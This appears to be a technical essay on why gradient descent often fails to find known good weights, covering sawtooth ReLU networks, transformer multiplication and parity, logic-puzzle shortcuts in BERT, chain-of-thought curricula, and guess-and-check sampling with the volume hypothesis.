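$$h(x) = 2\max(0, x) - 4\max(0, x - \tfrac12),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to $\tfrac12$ and falls back to 0 at $x = 1$. Now feed its output into a second copy. While $x$ covers the left half of the interval, $h(x)$ covers all of $[0,1]$, so the second copy traces a complete tent. On the right half, $h(x)$ runs back from 1 to 0 and the second copy traces another one. The result has two teeth and four straight pieces, and each further copy doubles the number of pieces. A copy takes one hidden layer of two neurons, so ten layers with 20 hidden neurons in total produce 1,024 pieces. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this construction to show that the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

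With a single hidden layer, each neuron bends the output at one input value, so $m$ neurons give at most $m + 1$ pieces. An exact copy of the ten-layer sawtooth therefore needs at least 1,023 neurons.

Allowing an approximation doesn't help much. The sawtooth crosses the level $\tfrac12$ once on each piece, 1,024 times in all. A shallow network with 100 neurons has at most 101 pieces, so it crosses that level at most 101 times. Between its crossings, the network stays on one side of the level while the sawtooth keeps alternating, so the two are on the same side for about half of inputs, and for at most about 55%.

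### How precise the weights have to be

Telgarsky's own version produces $2^n$ teeth from $3n + 4$ neurons. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases, and most of the pieces disappeared. A layer doubles the number of pieces only if every existing piece crosses that layer's kink at $\tfrac12$. If noise lowers one layer's peaks below $\tfrac12$, no piece reaches the next layer's kink, so that layer adds no pieces.

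A calculation with one adjustable number suggests that training usually couldn't repair the damage. Suppose all the weights of the ten-layer sawtooth are right, except that the input is multiplied by $1 + \delta$ before the first layer. With $\delta = 1/1024$, the teeth are half a tooth out of step by the right-hand end, and the mean squared error is $1/6$, the same as for an unrelated sawtooth. A mistake of about 0.1% in one factor therefore makes the network less accurate than a constant output of $\tfrac12$, which has an error of $1/12$.

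Gradient descent on this factor returns to $\delta = 0$ only if it starts within about 0.14% of it. From $\delta = 0.2\%$, it moves away from zero and settles in a local minimum near 0.24%, where the error is still about 0.15.

In a real network the other weights would also move, and changing some of them lowers the loss more easily than aligning the teeth does. Suppose a misaligned sawtooth $s(x)$ passes through an adjustable output scale $c$, giving $\tfrac12 + c\,(s(x) - \tfrac12)$. The error is then about $(1 + c^2)/12$, so gradient descent on $c$ shrinks it toward zero, which flattens the teeth instead of aligning them.

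### How many pieces ordinary networks have

If the good settings are this delicate, random initialisation should almost never produce one. Hanin and Rolnick proved that in a randomly initialised network, the average number of pieces per unit length along a line through input space is proportional to the number of neurons, rather than exponential in the number of layers.

A new piece begins only where some neuron switches on or off. For one neuron to switch many times, its input has to cross the same threshold repeatedly. This requires either very steep swings or small swings that all happen to straddle the threshold, and ordinary random weights produce neither.

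In a network with three hidden layers of 32 neurons each, every layer can cut each existing piece into at most 33, so there are at most $33^3 = 35{,}937$ pieces along a line. The typical number is about 96, one per neuron.

With two inputs, the pieces become flat regions of the plane, and a network with $N$ neurons typically has about $N^2/2$ of them, however its layers are arranged. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* illustrates this with two random networks. The one with two layers of ten neurons has 114 regions, and the one with five layers of five has 110.

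Training changes these counts surprisingly little. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, until they classified 95–98% of the test images correctly. The number of pieces along a line fell slightly at first, then recovered, and stayed close to the number of neurons.

Digit recognition may not need many pieces. In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick therefore tried tasks where more pieces should help. They trained the 96-neuron network on digits with partly random labels, and on random points in the plane, each randomly assigned to one of two classes. For the points, the predicted number of regions at the start was $96^2/2 = 4{,}608$. The number of regions rose as the network memorised more, but only by a small constant factor. Changing the step size or the scale of the initial weights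 made little difference. On the hardest memorisation task, training failed altogether. Hanin and Rolnick suggest the network may have been too small, which is plausible since it has only about 2,200 parameters.

These experiments are good evidence about ordinary training, but none of their tasks required exponentially many regions. Memorising 5,000 points in a plane never requires more than 5,000 regions, because parallel strips can separate the points. The theorem doesn't rule out training producing exponentially many either, because its constants depend on how steep the neurons' responses are and how tightly their biases cluster. Training could in principle increase both without limit.

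*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) also reports that in networks trained by reinforcement learning, the density of linear regions along the states the agent visits falls during training. Hanin and Rolnick conclude that depth may be useful more for helping optimisation than for letting a network express more functions.

### Starting with many pieces

If random initialisation gives few linear regions and training adds few, one remedy is to start with many and keep them during training. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, restricted the weights so that a network of depth $d$ has exactly $2^d$ regions from the start of training to the end. On convex functions of one variable, the trained networks were several orders of magnitude more accurate than randomly initialised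 ones.

A construction that Dmitry Yarotsky published in 2017 shows why so much accuracy is available. Let $h_k$ be the tent map composed $k$ times. Then

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{h_k(x)}{4^k},$$

and the right-hand side joins 1,025 points on the parabola with straight lines. If the output can draw on the input and on every layer, this takes 20 hidden neurons and has a root-mean-square error of about $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The best network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons has an error roughly a thousand times larger.

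So the gain for smooth convex functions is real, and gradient descent can achieve it within the restricted set of weights. But this doesn't show how generic trajectories behave, since both the starting point and the restriction were designed around a known family of solutions. Milkert and colleagues also extended the method to functions of several variables and to non-convex functions, in work they describe as preliminary.

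### The weak-approximation condition

The calculation with $\delta$ was for a start close to the sawtooth. For ordinary starts, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved more generally, in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, that gradient descent on a deep network can learn a target only if a shallow network can approximate the target at least slightly.

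"Slightly" has an exact meaning here. The targets take the values 1 and $-1$, and the loss is the hinge loss, the average of $\max(0, 1 - f(x)g(x))$ for target $f$ and network output $g$. A network that always outputs zero has loss 1. A family of networks weakly approximates a sequence of increasingly complicated targets $f_1, f_2, \dots$ if, for some polynomial $p$, it achieves a loss of at most $1 - 1/p(n)$ on each $f_n$. For example, if $p(n) = n^2$, a loss of 0.9999 is low enough at $n = 100$.

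Their main example is a square-wave version of the sawtooth. It divides $[0,1]$ into $2^n$ equal intervals and alternates between 1 and $-1$. A network of depth $n$ and modest width can compute it exactly. But Malach and colleagues showed that a network of depth $\sqrt n$ and width $p$ has a loss of at least

$$1 - \frac{2^{\sqrt n}(2p)^{\sqrt n}}{2^n}.$$

For $n = 100$, ten layers of width 100 can't improve on the zero function by more than about 0.00008.

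Why should the limits of shallow networks matter when the network in training is deep? While the outputs lie between $-1$ and 1, the slope of the loss along weight $w_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = -\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_i}(x)\right].$$

The derivative $\partial g/\partial w_i$ is a function of the input. Near an ordinary initialization it varies slowly, changing by at most a constant $L_0$ times the distance between two inputs. A shallow network can approximate any such function with a grid of bumps. If the derivative had a noticeable correlation with the target, this shallow network would too, and so would weakly approximate the target. If no shallow network can do that, the slope of the loss along each weight must be tiny.

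We can check this directly for the square wave. The contributions of two neighbouring intervals nearly cancel, because $f$ changes sign and the derivative barely changes. Summing over all pairs leaves a correlation of at most $L_0/2^{n+1}$, which for $n = 30$ is about $5 \times 10^{-10}\,L_0$. The gradient is as uninformative as it was for parity, but here there is only one target, and the gradient is uninformative because that target alternates much faster than the derivatives change.

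The rest of the proof extends this from the first step to the whole run. Tiny slopes move the weights very little, so the derivatives continue to vary slowly and the next slopes are tiny too. After $T$ steps the loss has fallen by at most a polynomial in $n$ times $T^2/\alpha(n)$, where $\alpha$ grows faster than any polynomial, so a polynomial number of steps barely reduces the loss. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length wouldn't help in practice, because a gradient this small is indistinguishable from zero at ordinary machine precision.

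The theorem has several conditions:

- The shallow networks have two hidden layers and a width of about $2d\,\alpha(n)^d$ for $d$ inputs. This grows so fast with $d$ that the result is only informative when the number of inputs stays fixed.
- Every step uses the exact average gradient over all inputs. SGD on single examples is excluded, and has to be, given Abbe and Sandon's specially constructed starts.
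- The activation must be differentiable, so ReLU isn't covered, although Malach and colleagues expect that an extension is possible.
- The start must be one near which the derivatives vary slowly. Xavier initialisation qualifies with high probability if the width exceeds the square of the depth, which for 100 layers means more than 10,000 neurons per layer.

The proof also uses the formula for the slope without showing that the outputs lie between $-1$ and 1. If some outputs start outside that range, training can lower the loss by shrinking them, without any information about the target.

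Starting at or near the sawtooth violates the last condition in the list, because the output's derivative with respect to a first-layer weight jumps between large positive and negative values from one piece to the next. So the theorem doesn't rule out that training that starts in the narrow well around $\delta = 0$ could succeed.

Statistical query learners receive only approximate averages. Malach and colleagues proved that an efficient learner of this kind can do slightly better than the zero function on a class of targets if and only if some polynomial-size set of fixed features, combined linearly, can do so too. No such set exists for the class of all parities.

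Malach and colleagues infer that essentially no target is both efficiently learnable and "truly deep". This is fair if "truly deep" means that shallow networks can't fit the target even crudely. But a shallow network's ability to fit the target is a necessary condition for efficient learning, not a sufficient one, and even a crude fit meets it. A deep network might start from a crude fit that a shallow network could also find, then improve it in ways a shallow network can't, much as training climbs a staircase function. Several well-known functions that three-layer networks fit far better than two-layer ones seem to meet the condition. Malach and colleagues left open whether gradient descent can learn those functions to arbitrary accuracy.

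### Two parameters and a high-dimensional target

The sawtooth network has finely tuned weights. One can also tune the model itself, so that gradient descent succeeds from a plain starting point with very few parameters. Yarotsky (2024) examined how few are enough in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*.

In his setting, a target is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the correct outputs on $d$ training examples. A model with $W$ parameters is any smooth map $\Phi$ from parameters to such lists. The loss is half the squared distance between $\Phi(w)$ and the target, and training is gradient flow on this loss, always starting from $w = 0$. A target is learnable if the loss tends to zero. When $W \geq d$, a simple linear model can learn every target, so the interesting case is $W < d$.

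Approximation is possible even with one parameter. The curve $\Phi(w) = (\sin w, \sin\sqrt2\,w)$ winds through the square $[-1,1]^2$ and eventually comes as close as desired to every point in it. At $w \approx 88.488$, it passes within about 0.001 of the target $(0.5, -0.5)$. But gradient flow starting from $w = 0$ stops at $w \approx -0.069$, where the output is $(-0.07, -0.10)$ and the loss has only fallen from 0.25 to 0.243. Yarotsky proved that for this curve, and for similar sine models with more parameters but still $W < d$, the set of learnable targets has zero volume. The same is true of every one-parameter model when $d \geq 2$, because $w$ can only move in one direction during a run.

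Two parameters are enough to change this. Yarotsky proved that for any probability distribution over targets in a finite number of dimensions, and any $\varepsilon > 0$, some two-parameter model learns a random target with probability above $1 - \varepsilon$. The construction divides the likely targets into boxes, then splits each box into smaller ones along one coordinate at a time. One parameter increases steadily, which moves the run from one stage to the next. At each stage the run goes around a corner into the smaller box that contains its target, which greatly improves the fit in one coordinate and slightly worsens it in another. The stages cycle through the coordinates, and the overall error shrinks to zero. A run could get stuck near the cuts, so the construction excludes targets in thin gaps between the boxes, whose total probability can be made as small as desired.

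Some failures are unavoidable whenever $W < d$. If the parameters have independent first-order effects at the start and $\Phi$ is twice continuously differentiable, there is a ball of targets that training cannot reach. Yarotsky proves this by picking a target near the initial output, in a direction perpendicular to every direction in which the output can initially move. The output's path would have to curve towards this target, but the loss would rise before the path curved far enough, so training gets trapped.

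A second argument needs no such conditions. Take $W = 2$ and any set of targets shaped like the surface of a ball, however distorted. Training for a time $t$ on each target gives a pair of parameters that depends continuously on the target. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, two opposite targets on the surface give the same pair, so the model has the same output for both and can't be close to both. But if every target on the surface were learnable, all their losses would be small after some common time. The surface therefore contains at least one missed target. When $d > 2$, such a surface fits into an arbitrarily small region around any target, so there are missed targets arbitrarily close to every learnable one.

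These results are compatible because a set can be dense and still have little total probability, as the rational numbers do on a line. A model that can approximate a dense set of targets arbitrarily well can do the same for all targets, but being able to learn a dense set doesn't guarantee being able to learn the rest, because a tiny change in the target can lead training into a trap.

The two-parameter model is an existence result. Its map is built around a distribution known in advance and requires an infinite hierarchy of stages. Yarotsky proved that models given by a single finite formula, using arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms and sines of bounded quantities, can learn only a set of targets with zero volume when $W < d$. These models include sigmoid networks of fixed size. They fail whatever the training method, because almost every target lies at a positive distance from everything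 they can output.

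## Multiplication and logic in transformers

The sawtooth and the two-parameter model are mathematical constructions, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, show a similar gap on familiar tasks such as multiplying two numbers or applying a list of rules. Researchers have built or found weights that solve these tasks, but ordinary training often doesn't reach such weights.

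A transformer takes as input a sequence of tokens, such as words or single digits, and keeps a list of numbers (a vector) for each position. In every layer, several attention heads give each position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on how well the vectors match. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, so the model can do only a fixed number of these rounds before it outputs a token. That token then becomes part of its input, so writing down intermediate results gives the model extra rounds of computation.

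### How far a carry travels

Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. Long multiplication gets digit $c_k$ of the product from a running sum $\hat c_k$, which includes the carry $r_{k-1}$ from the column before:

$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \lfloor \hat c_k/10 \rfloor.$$

For $47 \times 86$ this gives:

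| Column $k$ | Products in the column | Carry in | Running sum | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7 \times 6 = 42$ | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| 1 | $4 \times 6 + 7 \times 8 = 80$ | 4 | 84 | 4 |
| 2 | $4 \times 8 = 32$ | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| 3 | none | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The product of 47 and 86 is 4,042. Its hundreds digit is 0 rather than 2 because of the carry from the tens column, which includes the carry from the units, so that digit depends on all four digit products. Changing 47 to 46 gives 3,956, which differs in every digit. Even a model that writes the answer from right to left can't work out the carry from the digits it has already written, because the tens digit is 4 whether the column's sum was 84 or 14.

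### What the failed runs lack

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with two layers and four heads, starting from random weights, on 80,800 products of 4-digit numbers. Each example contained a problem and its answer, with all digits written right to left. The model got about 1% of products right, even after 60 passes through the data. A model with 12 layers and eight heads did no better.

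The small model did get about 81% of individual digits right. If it had known four of the eight digits and guessed the rest, the figure would have been 55%, so it had some information about the others too. It learned the digits in a definite order:

| Digit | Products in its own column | Products that reach it through the carry | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $c_0$ | 1 | 0 | learned early |
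| $c_1$ | 2 | 1 | learned early |
| $c_2$ | 3 | 3 | learned later |
| $c_3$ | 4 | 6 | not learned |
| $c_4$ | 3 | 10 | not learned |
| $c_5$ | 2 | 13 | not learned |
| $c_6$ | 1 | 15 | not learned |
| $c_7$ | 0 | 16 | learned early |

All 16 digit products can affect the leading digit, $c_7$. But during training the model is given the correct $c_6$ before it has to predict $c_7$, so it only needs an estimate of the full product that is off by less than five million. This is probably why the model learns $c_7$ so early.

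Bai and colleagues looked for what was missing by replacing one digit of a factor at a time and measuring how the model's scores for each answer digit changed. In the failed model, the scores for the middle digits of the answer didn't change properly when the low-order digits of the factors changed. The running sum $\hat c_k$ was also much harder to recover from the failed model's internal vectors than from those of a successful model with the same architecture.

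That successful model was trained differently. Its first examples included the steps of long multiplication between the problem and the answer. For $12 \times 34$, these steps were the partial products 48 and 360 and their sum 408. Each pass through the data removed eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. After 13 passes, the model solved all 1,000 test problems without writing any steps.

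Two layers are enough for the model to gather the digit products that determine each output digit. First-layer heads each attend to a pair of digits, one from each factor, and store information about their product at various positions in the sequence. When the model is about to write the digit $c_2$, second-layer heads collect the stored information on $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$, which belong to the same column as $c_2$, and on the products from lower columns that determine the carry.

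Bai and colleagues also fixed the problem more directly, by adding a term to the loss that rewards the model if a linear formula can recover the running sum $\hat c_k$ from two of its second-layer heads. With this term, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without training on written steps. It learned the outer digits first and the inner ones later, with $c_5$ last. The fix is specific to multiplication and requires knowing which intermediate quantity to reward, but it is good evidence that the model had failed because it lacked the running sum.

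Bai and colleagues describe the failed end point as a local optimum. A flat loss curve is weak evidence for that, because it could equally come from slow progress that doesn't show in the loss, as happens with sparse parities.

### How general the failure is

The title of that paper overstates the case, because ordinary training does work for some models. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, the source of the gradual-removal method, used 808,000 training problems and GPT-2 Small, a pretrained model with 117 million parameters. These were the shares of products it got right:

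| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem and answer only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Written steps, gradually removed | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Written steps throughout | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Deng and colleagues also list MathGLM-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% on 4-digit and 90% on 5-digit products without written steps. The smaller MathGLM models reached 56% and 60% on 5-digit products, which suggests that accuracy improves with scale, but slowly. Learning to multiply without written steps is therefore unlikely or slow for small models, but not impossible.

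Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, disputes the diagnosis. He argues that the long reach of the carry comes from writing the numbers as one sequence and processing them in a fixed number of rounds. If the products of single binary digits are arranged on a grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this local rule from numbers of 2 to 6 bits in about 15 seconds. By applying the rule repeatedly, the network correctly multiplied every tested pair, up to numbers of 4,096 bits. A transformer given the same grid also learned the single step perfectly, but errors dominated its output when it had to repeat the step on larger grids.

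I don't think this conflicts much with Bai and colleagues, whose claim concerns transformers that read sequences.

The grid already contains every digit product, and the training data give the correct next state after every step, so Wei's network is given far more information than a model trained only on problems and answers. Still, Wei shows how strongly the encoding and the architecture affect what training can reach. He also cites work by Qiu and colleagues that combined several training techniques, without changing the basic setup, and raised accuracy on 5-digit products from 0% to 99.9%.

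### Logic puzzles and shortcuts

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested BERT, a language model that Google researchers introduced in 2018, on puzzles made of facts, rules and a yes-or-no question. Suppose Alice is kind, and the rules are "if kind, happy", "if happy, calm" and "if happy and tall, rude". It takes two steps to prove that Alice is calm. She can't be proved rude, because no fact or rule makes her tall.

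A simple procedure solves all such puzzles. It applies every rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues set BERT's weights by hand to do this. The first layer parses the text, and each later layer applies one round of rules. With the standard model's 12 layers, these weights solved every puzzle that needed ten steps or fewer.

They then trained BERT on puzzles that needed at most six steps, which they generated in two ways. "Rules first" draws the facts and rules at random and works out the answer. "Answers first" decides which statements are true and then draws facts and rules that fit. Either method can produce every puzzle in the class, so a model that had learned the procedure would do well on both. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

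| Training puzzles | Test puzzles | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |

Training on a mixture of both gave high accuracy on each, but accuracy at six steps fell to 55.2% on a slightly altered version of the answers-first puzzles.

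Trained models use the number of rules as one shortcut. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so the answer is "yes" more often in puzzles with more rules. Among rules-first puzzles, the answer was "yes" for about 50% of those with 38 rules and 93% of those with 80. Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that the rule count no longer predicted the answer for puzzles with up to 80 rules. On the balanced data, the original model's accuracy at six steps dropped from 95.5% to 88.3%. Training on the balanced data raised accuracy at six steps on the answers-first puzzles from 57.3% to 68.1%.

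That is convincing evidence for this one shortcut, but removing the others by balancing the data would take many more puzzles. For one combination of the number of facts, the number of rules and the average rule length, 99.1% of the answers were "yes", so balancing those answers would take at least 55 times as many puzzles.

However, the shortcuts don't fit the training distribution perfectly. The hand-set weights make no mistakes on it, while the trained model got 4.5% of its six-step puzzles wrong. The correct procedure therefore fits the data slightly better than the weights that training reached. *Gradient based learning and black box optimization* (2024), an informal essay on this study, attributes the failure to some combination of gradient descent and the architecture. The dataset also contributed, since changing only the examples in the balancing experiment moved the end point closer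 to the correct procedure.

### Parity and sharp minima

A transformer's weights can also be written down for parity, the problem of deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a transformer with two layers and two heads that does this for strings of any length. Attention computes averages, so the first layer finds $k/n$, where $k$ is the number of ones and $n$ is the length including a start token. The transformer then tests whether $i = k$ at each position $i$. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and the other to even positions, and the difference between them shows whether position $k$ is odd. For the string 10110, $k = 3$, so the match is at position 3 and the parity is odd.

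The construction made no errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but its final score is very close to zero for long strings. For even $n$, the score is $\pm 2\tanh(c)/n^2$, where $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the heads favour their positions. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the output probability for an odd string is about 0.5000004. Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector by the spread of its entries, can amplify the score enough to move the probability close to 0 or 1.

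When Chiang and Cholak trained transformers of the same depth from random weights, none learned parity under any of the settings they tried. They also varied the one weight in their own solution that computes $k/n$, and the loss oscillated rapidly. The reason is easy to see for a string with 500 ones. If that weight is 0.1% too large, the signal falls halfway between positions 500 and 501 and cancels out. At 0.2% it falls on position 501 and the answer is wrong. As with the sawtooth, gradient descent could recover the solution only from very close by. (*A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives a later construction with three layers.)

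Is this a flaw of one clumsy construction? Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that it isn't. They measure a function's average sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. It is $n$ for parity, about $\sqrt n$ for the majority of the bits, and 1 for a function that just returns the first bit. They then add a small random change $\Delta$ to the weights $\theta$ of a transformer $T_\theta$ with outputs $\pm 1$ and consider

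$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x))^2\right].$$

However small the change, for long enough inputs this error is at least the average sensitivity divided by $n$, minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the vectors get longer. For parity the bound is close to 1, which is the error of a network that always outputs zero, so even a tiny random change ruins the solution on long strings.

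Averaging is again the cause, because a single bit among $n$ shifts an average by only about $1/n$. The network therefore needs either very large weights or strong amplification by layer normalisation for one bit to reverse the answer. Layer normalisation amplifies strongly only when the entries of its input vector are almost equal, and a random change to the weights usually makes them less equal. Such solutions take up little of parameter space. They are also hard for gradient descent to settle in, because with step size $\eta$ it overshoots by more each time in any direction where the curvature of the loss exceeds $2/\eta$.

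Hahn and Rofin note that their theorem describes the loss landscape for very long inputs and doesn't prove that training fails. In their experiments, training could succeed on short inputs. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and kept the runs that reached a very low error, including 39 runs on 25-bit parity. The parity solutions were sharper for longer inputs, while sharpness stayed low for less sensitive functions. On 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped when the loss fell. Training from ordinary starting points can therefore reach parity on a few dozen bits, and the theorem explains why this should get harder as inputs get longer.

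### Written steps as training data

Writing out intermediate results keeps the sharpness low. For the string 1011, a model can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, each of which depends only on the previous parity and the next bit. The sensitivity of each step then stays bounded however long the string is. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments, solutions that used such steps had low sharpness even at around 300 bits.

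The written steps also give gradient descent intermediate targets. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes how a parity of $k$ bits splits into a tree of two-bit parities, each with its own label in the loss. If the parity depends on 16 of 30 bits, a learner that sees only the final answer must distinguish about 145 million subsets. Each step at the bottom of the tree involves one of only 435 pairs. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favourable learning bound for the parity of all bits with written steps and a much less favourable one without them. A poor bound doesn't prove that learning is impossible.

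Gradually removing the written steps during training separates the benefit of learning from them from the benefit of extra computation when the model answers, because the finished model writes no steps. In the multiplication experiments of Bai and colleagues, the last stage used the same architecture and the same kind of examples as ordinary training, and therefore the same loss. The runs started from different points in parameter space. Ordinary training began with random weights, while the last stage began with weights shaped by thirteen passes of easier examples.

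Deng and colleagues got worse results on 7-digit products when they removed 16 tokens of the written steps per pass instead of eight, removed them from the end instead of the start, or kept the optimiser's running estimates after each removal. GPT-2 Small never learned to multiply 11-digit numbers with all the written steps removed. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) applies a similar curriculum to the parity of 16 out of 30 bits, using a four-layer transformer and four training stages. Its convergence proof relies on a specially designed attention pattern and on rounding the attention weights after every update, so it provides little evidence of how reliable the method is in ordinary training.

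The intermediate steps also have to be small enough for the model to learn. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), models with about 10.6 million parameters learned to compute the partial products of long multiplication but failed when they had to sum as many as nine of them at once.

### Current models

The BERT and parity experiments of 2022 used models that are tiny by today's standards, but current models still struggle to answer without written reasoning. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that most tested models solve over 90% of 3-digit multiplications this way, but even frontier models can't solve 5-digit ones. *Close enough?* (2026) found a pattern in the errors. Wrong tens digits had the correct parity 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance.

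Models can also get short tasks wrong. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, gave wrong answers for the parity of 11000 and for $127 \times 82$. Writing something down doesn't help if the hard part stays in a single step. In an example from *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.2 had to decide whether most of 25 bits were ones. It wrote that there were 13 ones, without going through the bits, and was wrong.

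The best results on long arithmetic are now close to perfect. *Sketchpad* (2026) tested ten models on 220 problems, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with up to 20 digits, and the strongest model solved 217. The paper's own system solved all 220 using a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, which works in small steps, each of which outputs a digit, a carry and the next operation. Results were worse in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to 8-digit multiplication and every model failed at 15 digits. A model that can run code avoids the problem because it only has to write the multiplication down. Among the somewhat older models in *AI-rithmetic* (2026), only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution kept its accuracy on long additions.

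Models have improved more clearly at logic. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) gave sixteen openly available models chains of "if A, then B" rules over random symbols. Most were at or near perfect accuracy up to 64 steps, and all five models tuned to give short, direct answers were still perfect at 128. A single chain is easier than the puzzles BERT faced, where rules can have several conditions and many don't lead to the answer. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tested whether models could work out which items are equivalent, and found that those without written reasoning had severe trouble with multi-step dependencies. Reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of steps before answering, got further, but their errors still accumulated as the chains grew.

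## Replacing gradient descent with random sampling or selective breeding

In Bai and colleagues' multiplication experiments, the path through parameter space determined whether training succeeded. One can measure the path's contribution by finding weights that fit the data without following a gradient, then comparing the resulting networks with ones trained by gradient descent. Researchers have found such weights by drawing them at random until they fit the data, and by letting people breed networks over many generations.

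### Guess and check

Guess and check draws all of a network's weights from a fixed distribution, tests whether the network fits the training data, and redraws them all if it doesn't. If each draw has probability $p$ of fitting, the search takes $1/p$ draws on average. No draw builds on an earlier one, so the search doesn't follow a path through parameter space. The accepted network is a random sample from all the settings that fit.

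In the two-valley example, suppose draws are uniform between $-1.5$ and 1.5 and any loss below zero counts as a fit. Only settings between about $-1.27$ and $-0.73$ fit, which is 18% of the range, so guess and check needs between five and six draws on average. It always ends in the better valley, which gradient descent with small steps misses in almost half its runs.

That advantage rarely holds in larger problems, because $p$ shrinks quickly as data are added. A function that assigns binary labels by coin toss matches $n$ given labels with probability $2^{-n}$. Matching 32 labels takes about 4.3 billion draws, or 72 minutes at a million draws per second, and matching 64 takes about 580,000 years at the same rate. With ten classes instead of two, matching 30 labels takes about $10^{30}$ draws.

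### Why random networks favour simple functions

These figures are for random functions, and a network with random weights doesn't compute a random function. Consider a single neuron that outputs the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$, where both inputs are $1$ or $-1$ and the three parameters are independent draws from the same normal distribution. There are 16 possible functions of two such inputs:

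| Function | How many | Probability of each | Average draws to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, or a copy of one input or its opposite | 6 | 10.8% | 9 |
| "And" or "or", with or without negations | 8 | 4.4% | 23 |
| Parity of the two inputs, or its opposite | 2 | 0 | never |

If all 16 functions were equally likely, finding any given one would take 16 draws on average. But a neuron with random weights is more likely to compute a function that depends on one input or none, because many different weights produce such functions. For example, it copies $x_1$ whenever $w_1$ is larger than $|w_2| + |b|$.

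*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reviews evidence that the same holds for larger networks. Pérez, Louis and Camargo reported in 2019 that the probability that a random network computes a given function varies by orders of magnitude and falls roughly exponentially with the length of the function's shortest description. This simplicity bias is present before any training and comes from the architecture and the distribution of the weights. Mingard and colleagues found that the bias weakens when the weights put the network in a chaotic regime, and that the network then generalises less well.

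The bias lowers the cost of guess and check for simple targets, and it can also make the result accurate on new inputs. Berchenko and, separately, Buzaglo and colleagues worked out this argument in 2024. Suppose random weights compute the target with probability $p_*$. The search stops at the latest when it draws the target, so it makes at most $1/p_*$ draws on average. A function that is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The chance that the search accepts such a function before it reaches the target is therefore at most

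$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)^n}{p_*}.$$

If the target has a probability of one in a million, 200 examples are enough to keep the chance of ending with more than 10% error below 0.1%. The method uses no gradient, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula. The program search of Singhal and colleagues worked in much the same way. GPT-5 supplied the guesses, and correct parity programs were common among them.

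### The volume hypothesis

These results show that sampling can generalise, but not whether gradient descent generalises for the same reason. Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that it roughly does, and that SGD behaves almost like a Bayesian sampler. The prior is the distribution of functions that random networks compute. Conditioning it on a perfect fit to the training data gives the posterior, which is also the distribution of results from guess and check.

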